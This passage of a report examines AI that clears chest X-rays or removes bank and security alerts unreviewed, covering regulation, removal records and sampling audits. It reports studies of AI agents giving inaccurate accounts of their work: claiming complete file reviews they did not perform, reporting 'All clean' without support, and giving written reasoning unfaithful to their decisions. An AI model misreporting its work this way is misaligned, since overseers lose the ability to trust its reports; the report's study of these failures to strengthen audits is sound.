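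Plesner's team next asked whether the AI's mistakes were worse than the radiologists'. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) summarised their 2024 study of 1,961 patients in *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it missed 158 abnormal X-rays, the same number as the original reports had missed. A chest radiologist then graded every miss as critical, clinically significant or insignificant, without knowing whether it came from the AI or a report.

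When the AI's recall matched the radiologists' at 87.2%, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Plesner thinks this is likely because radiologists consider the patient's circumstances when they interpret a scan and the AI does not. An AI that merely equals human recall would therefore do more harm. At stricter thresholds, with recall of at least 98%, the AI made fewer critical misses than the radiology reports and cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays.

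Most of the alert studies count errors without grading how serious they are. An organisation could therefore require its AI to miss no more cases than its analysts do and still end up with more serious misses. The Danish method of blind grading would reveal this, and it needs only one experienced reviewer and a list of the cases that either the AI or the analysts missed.

### Results across countries and in live use

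*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that clears chest X-rays. The table is based on counts from this review, which reconstructed most of them from each study's published performance figures.

| Setting | Share cleared | Abnormal among those cleared | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (the 2023 study) | 8.5% | 7.7% | 99.1% |
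| A Singapore hospital | 28.6% | 5.0% | 97.6% |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 0.08% | 96.2% |
| Sites across India | 99.8% | 0.10% | 66.7% |
| Preventive check-ups in Russia | 54.8% | 0.09% | 99.9% |

The Danish and Indian rows show that the miss rate and recall can differ widely in practice. In India, the AI was wrong about only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared, the same rate as the example bank's AI, but it cleared a third of the abnormal ones. In Denmark, 1 in 13 cleared X-rays was abnormal, but the AI cleared fewer than 1% of the abnormal ones. The difference comes mainly from how common disease was. About 72% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, compared with 0.3% of the Indian ones.

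The Russian study is the only large one in the review that ran on a live stream of patients, and the reviewers carried it out themselves. Its recall of 99.9% looks too high. The reviewers counted 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although they put the usual range at 1% to 20%, and they recorded no false positives among more than 575,000 X-rays. One possible explanation is that they counted every X-ray the AI passed to a radiologist as abnormal. If only 5% were really abnormal, the 290 known misses would mean a recall of about 99%, and at 1% it would be about 95%. Those figures might still be acceptable for a check-up programme.

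Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The evidence is weaker than the number of X-rays suggests, because only two of the 11 studies were prospective and the reviewers judged five to be at high risk of bias. The results support the narrower claim that, in hospitals like those where it was tested, an AI with a strict threshold can clear a modest share of X-rays while missing few serious cases.

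Some clinics already use software that clears scans without a human reader. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, installed ChestLink for preventive check-ups so that healthy patients could go home quickly. In tests on about 20,000 chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, ChestLink could report 15% to 20% as normal with 99.9% recall, according to Oxipit's *Transforming Radiology Workflows*. But Dutch law requires a physician to validate each result, so the hospital uses ChestLink to sort scans and has not moved to fully autonomous reporting.

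### What regulators require of clearing and triage devices

In the United States, AutoPap needed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, and a prospective trial in the laboratories where it would be used. Radiology triage software usually takes the easier 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunit's triage software, which leaves every scan in the reading queue, qualified with a test on 954 X-rays. The FDA also expects a radiologist to read the scans processed by image analysers. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes the agency as describing these devices as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist".

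Europe separates permission to sell a device that clears scans from permission to use it unsupervised. ChestLink was the first product to receive a European safety certificate (a CE mark, in risk class IIb) for autonomously reporting chest X-rays that show no abnormality. But Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report, which makes reporting without a human reader illegal there. They would like the rules to change once regulators have agreed on safety thresholds, a definition of "normal" and a plan for checks after launch.

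A looser definition of "normal" lets the AI clear more X-rays. One Danish study, for example, distinguished "normal" X-rays from "unremarkable" ones, which could include minor findings. Patients with a normal X-ray may still need follow-up. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear.

Checks after launch also differ between AI that clears scans and AI that only triages them. Radiology departments normally find errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one radiologist's report with another's. These audits cannot cover scans that no radiologist has reported. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists report a random sample of cleared X-rays, because staff report too few incidents with medical devices for a hospital to rely on complaints. With a triage device, ordinary work provides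 much of this checking, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan the device did not flag.

### The petition to replace premarket review

In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of the radiology software maker Harrison.ai to rely less on checks before launch and more on checks afterwards. The FDA published the request in December as *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025; docket FDA-2025-P-5560). The petition covered triage software and software that detects or diagnoses disease on scans, none of which may remove a scan from the radiologist's review.

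Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a proposal to let companies that already have a 510(k) clearance launch further products of a similar type without a new filing. An earlier triage clearance would cover only new triage products, and companies would have to train users, disclose more about each product and monitor its performance after launch. According to the petition, the existing process was slow and left American hospitals with fewer AI tools than European ones. The government had proposed a similar exemption in January 2021 and then dropped it. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports that officials found no evidence that anyone had consulted the FDA about it.

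Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the new petition. RSNA (2026) argued that failures of radiology AI may appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses instead of an obvious malfunction, and that systems for monitoring devices after launch were underdeveloped. The National Center for Health Research objected in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that routine testing could come too late, after errors had harmed many patients.

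Rather than outright rejection, the American College of Radiology (2026) wanted conditions, including an independent national registry to compare each product's performance across hospitals. It also passed on members' concern that the work of proving safety would shift from manufacturers to hospitals, which would not be paid for it. Small practices would have to trust the manufacturer, much as a small bank has to trust the vendor that sells it an alert-closing model.

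The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page response that Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency said that one clearance does not show that a company can validate a different product. Over several years, it had put every application for one type of detection software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those companies had earlier clearances. The agency suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review planned updates in advance.

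In its response, the FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes in a device. Whether a patient has the disease may not be known until after a mistaken output has done harm. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA was describing tools whose scans a radiologist always sees. A radiologist is even less likely to notice an error on a scan that software has cleared, so the argument for relying on checks after launch is weaker still for devices that clear scans.

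### What carries over to banks and security centres

The trial designs are the part of this evidence that banks can best reuse. A bank could copy AITIC by putting every alert through two procedures for a few months, then counting the cases that only one of them found. One procedure would be ordinary review, and the other would combine AI removal of alerts with AI help for analysts. The bank should also test the AI help without removal, since AITIC could not separate their effects. AutoPap's history suggests introducing the AI cautiously, first to recheck alerts that analysts have dismissed, and then to remove a capped share of alerts before analysts see them, excluding alerts about the riskiest customers.

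Error rates from medical imaging do not carry over to money laundering or network security, where people adapt to avoid detection. AITIC's miss rate should be a fair guide to the following year if the women screened, the scanners and the software stay much the same. A bank's miss rate measured in January may be far too low by December, because launderers change their methods. Attackers on computer networks can also buy or rent security products and test their methods against them.

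A cancer that the AI misses this year may be larger and easier to see at the next screening, even if the same AI scores that scan, whereas a money launderer has no reason to become more conspicuous over time.

Banks and security centres learn about some misses from outside, as screening programmes do from interval cancers. Police may ask about a customer whose alerts the AI closed, or ransomware may reveal that an attacker entered months earlier. Investigators can then check whether the AI removed an alert that would have exposed the case. But most women with a growing breast tumour will eventually get a diagnosis, whereas successful laundering and spying may never be discovered. A bank therefore learns very little from not hearing from the police, while a screening programme can take some reassurance from a low number of reported interval cancers.

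## Explaining the removal of an alert that nobody reviewed

Outside sources tell a bank about few of the launderers it missed, so people inside the bank must be able to question its AI's decisions to remove alerts. An analyst who opens an alert can treat the explanation of its score as a lead and soon find out whether it was a good one. A risk owner, validator or auditor reviewing a removed alert has less to go on. They may read the explanation a year later, without ever having seen the case, and must decide whether the AI was right.

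### What each reader needs to know

The Dutch Banking Association sets out why people in different roles need explanations. The right-hand column of this table adds what each role needs when the AI removes the alert.

| Role | Purpose of the explanation | For a removed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Understand why the system raised an alert, so they can investigate it | Needed only if someone samples or reopens the alert |
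| Risk and model owners | Show when the system does and does not raise alerts, overall and case by case | A record of each removal, and counts by kind |
| Compliance staff | Check that the bank follows its policy | Analysis of coverage and the remaining risk |
| Developers, validators and regulators | Understand the model technically | Enough detail to rerun a removal |

An auditor looking at one of the example bank's 60,000 removals could ask why the AI removed that alert, which kinds of alert it removes, or why the bank accepts missing some laundering cases. Explaining what lowered the alert's score answers only the first question. For the second, the auditor needs counts of removed alerts by detection rule, customer group and laundering method, which may reveal a coverage gap that no single removal would. For the third, nothing inside the model can justify accepting the remaining risk.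 Management has to make that decision, based on measured misses and what other controls would catch.

The Wolfsberg Group tells banks to explain which risks a monitoring system covers, how the bank designed and calibrated the model, and how people use its output. Coverage corresponds to the question about kinds of alert, and design helps with the question about a single removal. The advice on use is mostly for investigators, who need to know why an alert reached them. No investigator receives a removed alert, so the main part of that advice that still applies is the bank's agreed tolerance for missed activity.

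### How feature attributions work

A feature is a fact that a model uses, such as a customer's total cash deposits over three months. A feature attribution shows how much each feature raised or lowered a particular score. SHAP, a common method, starts from a baseline, often the average score. The features' contributions add up exactly to the difference between the baseline and the score. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) explains this for a system that looks for market manipulation.

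Suppose the example bank's average score is 2%, its removal threshold is 0.5%, and an alert concerns a student who has lent out an account. The model uses two features: the money leaves within a day, and the payments are small. Calculating SHAP values requires the average score the model would give if only some of these features were known.

| Facts the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% |
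| Money leaves within a day | 3.2% |
| Payments are small | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.4% |

Fast withdrawal adds 1.2 points if the model learns of it first, but only 0.2 points if the model already knows that the payments are small. SHAP takes the average, +0.7. Small payments lower the score by 2.8 or 1.8 points, depending on the order, for an average of −2.3. Together the contributions give the final score, in percentage points:

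$$2.0+0.7-2.3=0.4$$

The score is below the threshold, so the bank removes the alert. An auditor can see that the fast withdrawal raised the score, but the small payments lowered it by more. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model trained to detect phishing. The model classified an unwanted newsletter as legitimate because professional phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed weaker signals such as "FREE".

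A display designed for analysts may hide why an alert was removed. The Dutch Banking Association gives the example of an alert with a score of 0.97 and lists the three groups of features that contributed most, with shares of 80%, 15% and 3%. For the student's alert, the shares of the change in score would be 144% for small payments and −44% for fast withdrawal, which would confuse most readers. A screen that listed only the features that raised suspicion would omit the reason for the removal.

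Averaging the size of each feature's contribution over many alerts, without its plus or minus sign, hides whether the feature usually raises or lowers scores. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) averaged sizes this way across flagged transactions and found that the transaction amount mattered most. Five audit and compliance professionals then rated explanations of 20 flagged transactions and said the explanations gave them language for drafting audit findings. Neither the averages nor the ratings covered transactions that the system had not flagged. A bank that wants to know which kinds of alert its AI removes would do better to count the removed alerts by type.

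### Why attributions cannot assign a missed case to a risk

The Dutch Banking Association uses attributions to estimate how well a model covers each laundering risk. A bank links every feature to a risk, adds up the contributions across all its alerts, and gets a rough number of alerts for each risk. The Association warns against using the same method to see whether missed cases cluster, because the score of a missed case is too low to reflect the customer's behaviour. It tells banks to have analysts assign those cases to risks by judgement.

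A model often misses a case because it gives little weight to the behaviour that should have raised suspicion. The attribution comes from the same model, so it reveals least about the laundering methods the model overlooks most. If the bank links fast withdrawals to money mules, the student's alert adds only 0.7 points to that risk. If a routine transfer abroad had added 0.8 points, the bank would have assigned the case to the wrong risk. If the model had no feature for fast withdrawals, the alert would have added nothing to the money-mule risk.

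*NLLog* (2026) ran into a related difficulty with attributions for suspicious computer logs. The researchers deleted the sentences with the highest attributions and measured the percentage fall in the model's score. The average fall on one set of logs was 55%, which suggests that the attributions had identified evidence the model relied on. But the researchers excluded the anomalies that the model had missed, because their scores were close to zero and made the percentages unstable. For example, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 is 50% but means very little. The 55% is therefore evidence only about attributions for anomalies the model caught.

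Attributions can still help an auditor see what lowered a score, as with the newsletter, but someone has to read the file to find out what the customer was doing. If the example bank could find these files, it would have to read 60 a year.

### Evidence of innocence and absence of suspicion

A bank that closes alerts because they scored low is relying on an absence of suspicion. Evidence of innocence, meaning a fact that explains the alert, is a stronger reason for removal because a reviewer can check it without trusting the model. For example, an equipment register might show that the machine scanning the network is the organisation's own security scanner, running on schedule.

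A search that finds nothing is harder to classify. Its value depends on how likely it was to find something if the threat were real. Suppose an alert has a 2% chance of being an attack, and that the search always comes back empty for harmless alerts. If the search would find traces of 90% of attacks, an empty result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it would find traces of only 20% of attacks, the chance is still about 1.6%. Both records would say "No related activity found", so a reviewer needs to know where the AI searched and over what period.

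The Dutch Banking Association recommends including features that indicate lower risk, such as stable past behaviour, and says that payments to government agencies can also be useful. These features make closures easier to interpret, but they describe the customer's general habits more than the activity that raised the alert, and evidence of innocence is most convincing when it explains the particular payment or login. This is a particular weakness with student accounts, because a launderer who borrows one also benefits from the student's genuine history of ordinary spending. An attacker who takes over a trusted computer benefits from its history in the same way.

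### What an agent searched for before it closed the alert

A language-model agent gathers its own evidence, so a reviewer also has to know whether it searched properly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced the AIDA system and tested five other common ways of organising such an agent. Some made a few searches and decided, some searched repeatedly, and some reviewed their own conclusions. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the same alerts as AIDA. Each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

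These mistakes were closely associated with empty searches. An approach called ReAct, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Ordinary statistics can make dismissing alerts after empty searches look harmless, because more than four in five of these dismissals were correct across the five approaches (937 correct and 211 wrong). Some of the attacks for which searches found nothing may have been harder to investigate, so the comparison does not prove that empty results caused the dismissals.

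Four of the approaches also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody will check a dismissal. Asking the agent to review its own work did not help. On review, one approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The first approach made 74 of its 95 changes without any new evidence.

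AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. On average, it made 2.78 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.93 before an escalation. It caught 97% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%, partly because they missed attacks, which made up 18% of the sample.

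AIDA also has one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it and a third act as judge. The judge correctly overturned 31 proposals, all of them to escalate harmless alerts. The debate saved analysts some work but caught no attacks that the first agent had missed, so the improvement in recall must have come from how the first agent gathered and weighed evidence. Models also have difficulty judging whether an investigation was thorough. In a second simulated attack, AIDA searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss it.

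A reviewer cannot rely on the agent's own account of its searches. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by having them review small collections of files and report the scope of their work. The researchers counted a file as read if even one of its distinctive lines had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

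The tasks were reviews of code and documents, and another language model classified the reports, so the percentages may not apply to alerts. But the remedy does not depend on the exact rate. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) notes that a log of an agent's tool calls can show what the agent requested and what came back, whereas its explanation records only what it said. The two can differ even when the agent did some real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" when a log line showed only that a check had finished running.

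### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

An agent may describe its searches accurately and still give a reason that its decision was not based on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A reviewer convinced by this reasoning may then trust a decision that was made for other reasons.

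Written reasons carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model tried to predict what the first would decide about a similar case, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations reduced the second model's error rate by 11% to 37%. For example, raising its accuracy from 70% to 78% would cut its error rate from 30% to 22%, a reduction of about 27%.

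However, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. At a rate of 5%, the example bank would have 3,000 such explanations among its 60,000 removals, and their wording would not distinguish them from the rest.

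A bank can test a stated reason for removing an alert by changing the input and running the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of unexpected behaviours. One model misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. The researchers also gave another model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of what such edits would do.

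To test the stated reason for removing the student's alert, the bank replaces the small payments with typical ones. The score rises from 0.4% to 3.2%, well above the threshold, so the payments did decide the removal. The test doesn't show that they were a good reason for it. The replacement values need to be realistic, and because an agent's answers vary, the bank should run each version several times.

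Buyers cannot yet leave this testing to model developers. As of November 2026, no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' written reasoning was faithful, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

### What a removal record should contain

If nobody reviewed an alert's removal, someone must be able to reconstruct it later from the record. The European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), part of its new anti-money-laundering regulation, requires banks to keep a record of their assessments of suspicious activity, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they filed a report. The article does not mention automated closures. A bank that read it as covering only human assessments would have no record of automated closures, which need one most because nobody reviewed them.

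| What to keep | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The alert and the data available at the time | See the case as it stood, without later corrections |
| Versions of the model, detection rule and any written instructions, with the threshold | Rerun the decision |
| The score, with the features that raised it and those that lowered it | See what outweighed the suspicious signs |
| The ground for removal: a harmless cause, a thorough search, or a low score alone | Pick out removals that rest only on statistics |
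| For an agent, every search and its result, with empty and failed searches marked separately | Check whether the agent looked in the right places |
| The agent's stated reason, apart from the evidence | Compare the account with the log |
| Checks that the AI did not complete | Judge whether the removal was premature |
| The kind of alert, customer or system | Count removals by kind and look for gaps |
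| The approved limit on misses, and who approved it | Challenge the decision to accept the risk |
| Any later review, reopening or correction | Find similar removals that may also be wrong |

Software should add later entries without overwriting earlier ones, as AIDA's ledger does. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a correction cannot tell what information the AI had when it removed the alert. It also matters whether a search came back empty or failed, because a search that timed out provides no evidence about whether there was anything to find.

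Suppression can make some rows impossible to fill in. The organisation can still keep each version of the detector, the reason for each change, and the raw data for as long as it can afford to, so that a reviewer can rerun an older version.

### Can measured performance replace explanation?

All this costs money, and a bank might reasonably ask supervisors to judge its AI by results instead. The Dutch Banking Association leans towards this view. It says people justify their decisions with narratives, whereas a model's decisions can be explained only by features and their relative importance, so the emphasis shifts to showing that the model is effective and well governed. A bank with 97% recall and no explanations may catch more launderers than one with 80% recall and a good explanation for every closure.

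People are also worse at explaining their decisions than this comparison implies. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six real cases from their own systems. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. Of their 72 verdicts, 60 were correct, but they gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those. In a case about software developers' ordinary network traffic, 11 analysts reached the right verdict but only one could explain why. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations.

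The study covers one centre, and the time limit may have made the explanations worse. Moosmann and colleagues also list one case as a false alarm that a footnote describes as a true one, which leaves some doubt about the answer key. Still, requiring an AI to explain every closure correctly would hold it to a standard that these analysts did not meet. The researchers rejected answers such as "everything is normal" because they only restated the verdict. A removal record that gives "low risk" as the reason should be rejected on the same grounds.

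Some results take years to arrive, as with the example bank's student accounts. But an auditor who learns that small payments usually outweigh fast withdrawals in the score can immediately ask how many launderers keep their payments small. Past recall is also a poor guide to a laundering method that did not exist when the bank measured it, but a reviewer who understands what lowers a score can sometimes predict which new methods will get through.

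Explanations cannot replace measurement either. Each of the bank's 60 wrong removals would come with a reason that sounded much like the reasons for the 59,940 correct ones. Where real cases are plentiful and well labeled, the bank should rely mostly on measured performance, and a detailed explanation of every closure adds little. For rare threats, it needs reasons that a reviewer can test. It needs the removal record in either case, because without one nobody can recheck the removed alerts and find out how many removals were wrong.

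### What a bank may tell its customers

Supervisors and auditors can ask for these records, but customers usually cannot. The same regulation (European Union, 2024) allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI, although some of these decisions require meaningful human intervention. The Dutch Banking Association says that the regulation also limits what banks may disclose to individuals, since detailed information about the system could help criminals evade it. It cites a 2024 Dutch case involving the online bank bunq, in which the court confirmed that anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh a customer's request for a detailed explanation of a model. Courts are still working out the limits.

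The argument for secrecy is especially strong for removals, because telling a customer why the AI closed an alert would show a launderer how to get the next payment through. Most customers whose alerts the AI closes also have nothing to complain about, and may never know there was an alert.

A customer is more likely to have a grievance if the AI leaves their alerts in the queue while closing similar ones about other people. If it closed alerts about native clients more readily than alerts about foreign ones, foreign clients would face more questions about ordinary payments but couldn't see that they were being treated differently. The regulation's preamble describes an indirect remedy for people who cannot get access to information about a suspicious activity report. They can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed their data lawfully, and the authority can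 tell them the result. To detect this unequal treatment, the authority would need the bank's records of both closed and investigated alerts.

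## Monitoring removed alerts after launch

Records of removed alerts are of little use until someone investigates some of those alerts. A bank that only ranks its alerts can usually skip this step, because its analysts will investigate low-scoring alerts anyway if they get far enough down the queue. Each verdict then shows whether the score was right.

Once an AI starts removing alerts, the bank still learns about false alarms without extra work, because analysts open the alerts that remain. To learn about misses, it has to pay someone to investigate alerts that the AI removed. The Dutch Banking Association accepts that in live use a bank can usually calculate only precision directly and has to estimate recall.

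Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, studied filters that decide which items people will review, such as documents in a lawsuit. They proved that labeling reviewed items, however many, cannot set any useful limit on the number of relevant items that the filter excluded. For example, analysts at two banks could review identical alerts and reach identical verdicts even though one bank's AI had wrongly removed 600 alerts and the other's had wrongly removed none. An auditor could not tell the two banks apart from the reviewed alerts alone.

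They also proved a minimum size for the audit. To show that fewer than *m* relevant items are hidden among *N* excluded ones, an auditor must inspect a number of excluded items roughly proportional to *N*/*m*, even if none are relevant. If the bank halves the number of misses it wants to rule out, it must therefore check about twice as many items.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the example bank's auditors investigate 500 of the 60,000 removed alerts, chosen at random, and find that the AI was right about all of them. The lower bound on recall used in validation has a counterpart here, an upper limit on the miss rate after *n* clean checks:

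$$U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 checks, the limit is 0.6%, or about 360 missed cases. With 1,940 cases reaching analysts, recall could be as low as 84% (1,940 out of 2,300).

| Removed alerts checked, none wrong | Upper limit on miss rate | Missed cases at that limit | Recall at that limit | Chance that the example bank's sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,770 | 52% | 90% |
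| 500 | 0.6% | about 360 | 84% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 180 | 92% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 60 | 97% | 5% |

If the example bank checked about 3,000 removed alerts and found no misses, the upper limit would fall to 0.1%. But the bank's true miss rate is also 0.1%, so it should expect about three misses in 3,000 checks and will almost never find none. Three misses would put the upper limit near 0.26%, or 155 cases, which supports recall of 93%. To have a slightly better than even chance of showing that recall is above 95%, the bank would need to check about 10,000 alerts a year, a sixth of those the AI removes.

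The Dutch Banking Association admits that samples tend to be small because analysts' time is scarce, and that the margin of error is therefore high. A bank could pool its samples over several years, but only if the model and the launderers' methods had stayed much the same.

The last column of the table shows that a bank is more likely to get a clean result if it checks fewer alerts. The example bank has a 90% chance of one if it checks 100 alerts and a 5% chance if it checks 3,000. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same problem in document searches, where a small sample that finds nothing misleadingly suggests perfect recall. People who evaluate their own work therefore have a perverse incentive to sample less. Reporting the upper limit removes this incentive, because 100 clean checks support recall of only 52%.

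*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, describes a bank that closes low-risk alerts automatically, checks a sample of them, and tracks the percentage it closed wrongly. That percentage can be tiny even when recall is poor, so a bank that tracks it should also use its sample to estimate the most cases it could plausibly have missed, and report that estimate beside the number of cases its analysts found.

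### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already audit discarded material in this way. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too big to read. Grossman and Cormack explain that keyword searches or software select documents for people to review, and lawyers presume that the rest, called the null set, are not relevant. In an elusion test, reviewers check that presumption by reading a random sample of the null set. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate. For a bank, the null set is the removed alerts, and the elusion rate is the miss rate among them.

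ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in this work, explains the test's appeal in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them for a useful estimate of recall. An elusion rate is easier to obtain and interpret.

US courts have accepted elusion testing. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about neck-worn fans in which, after a dispute over missing emails, an agreed order required the plaintiff to do the test. Mondaq's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes another case, in which a court found the test a reasonable and proportional way to learn whether agreed keywords had missed documents.

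Habit has sometimes determined the sample size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions an "odd fixation" on 2,399 documents, a sample that gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin is a roundabout way of stating the sample size. For the example bank, the margin would also be misleading. It describes the worst case, in which about half of the documents are relevant, and would amount to 1,200 of the bank's 60,000 alerts. If 2,399 removed alerts all proved harmless, the upper limit would be 0.12%, or about 75 cases.

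An elusion test also doesn't detect mistakes that people make in the documents they do review. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant. Suppose the example bank's analysts see 1,940 reportable cases but recognise only 79% of them, so they report about 1,533 and wrongly dismiss 407. An auditor who sampled only the removed alerts would count 1,533 cases found and about 60 missed, and conclude that the bank reports 96% of its cases, when it actually reports 77%.

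Legal review is easier to audit than alert removal. The document collection usually stays fixed, so one test at the end may be enough, while a bank's alerts keep changing. The opposing side in a legal case also has every reason to challenge a weak test, while the launderers who benefit from a bank's missed alerts won't report them.

### Choosing which removed alerts to check

The *N*/*m* minimum applies to an audit that must work wherever the misses are. A bank with some idea of where to look can find a coverage gap much sooner. Suppose all 60 of the example bank's misses are among 6,000 removed alerts about student accounts, and the other 54,000 removals are correct. The bank can check 3,000 alerts a year. It could choose them all at random, or check 1,500 from each group.

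| | Student accounts | All other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts removed | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 60 | 0 |
| Checks, if all are random | 300 | 2,700 |
| Misses found, on average | 3 | 0 |
| Checks, if split evenly | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Misses found, on average | 15 | 0 |
| Removed alerts that each check stands for, if split evenly | 4 | 36 |

With random checks spread over the year, the bank would take about four months on average to find its first miss, and would lose about 20 cases in that time. With the even split, it would take three or four weeks and lose about four cases.

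Results from the even split must be weighted. Each student-account check represents four removed alerts, so 15 misses imply 60 in total, which is correct. If the auditor forgot the weights, 15 misses in 3,000 checks would suggest a miss rate of 0.5%, or 300 cases. The even split also gives the bank less information about the other alerts. If 1,500 checks of those alerts found no misses, the bank still could not rule out about 108 misses among them, compared with about 60 after 2,700 such checks.

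A bank can do this only for gaps it already suspects, so part of the sample should always be random. It can use the rest for alerts that scored just under the threshold, rare categories, and cases where a miss would do the most harm.

Banks often concentrate their below-the-line sampling on alerts near the threshold, as U.S. Bank did. For models that generate alerts themselves, the Dutch Banking Association favours checks just below the threshold, because real cases are so rare among a bank's customers that a random sample would have to be enormous. The bank then estimates recall by extrapolating from the cases it checked to those with lower scores. The Association calls this method promising but says it rests on statistical assumptions and needs more work.

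The main assumption behind extrapolating from checks just below the threshold is that real cases become steadily rarer as scores fall. This may be true of missed cases that were hard to classify, but not of a laundering method that the model never learned to recognise. If small payments push the student accounts far below the threshold, the checks will miss them and the extrapolation will wrongly suggest that few cases remain undetected. Closed alerts are easier to sample at random than the whole customer base because a detector has already selected them, so a bank that closes alerts has less reason to rely on extrapolation.

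As in validation, the bank should set the sample and the pass mark in advance. If it uses that sample to adjust the threshold, it needs a new one.

### How reviewers should check the sample

A reviewer who knows that the AI closed an alert, and that such closures are almost always right, has little reason to look hard. The bank can avoid this by leaving a random share of low-scoring alerts in the ordinary queue, with no score or label to identify them. Sophos used a similar arrangement. Analysts also see these alerts while there is still time to act, whereas an audit six months later may find an attack that has already succeeded.

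This would also help with a weakness that the Dutch Banking Association acknowledges. Reviewers often investigate sampled cases less fully, perhaps without contacting the client, so a finding of "no suspicion" may be less reliable in the sample than in ordinary work. If reviewers recognise only half of the reportable cases this way, the miss rate could be as high as 1.2%, rather than 0.6%, even after 500 checks find nothing. That would mean about 720 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 73%.

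Even a full investigation will miss some cases, so a more experienced investigator should repeat some of the checks, as in a shadow run. If the second investigator does not see the first verdict, disagreements between the two will show how often a single reviewer misses something.

### Planted cases, incidents and drift

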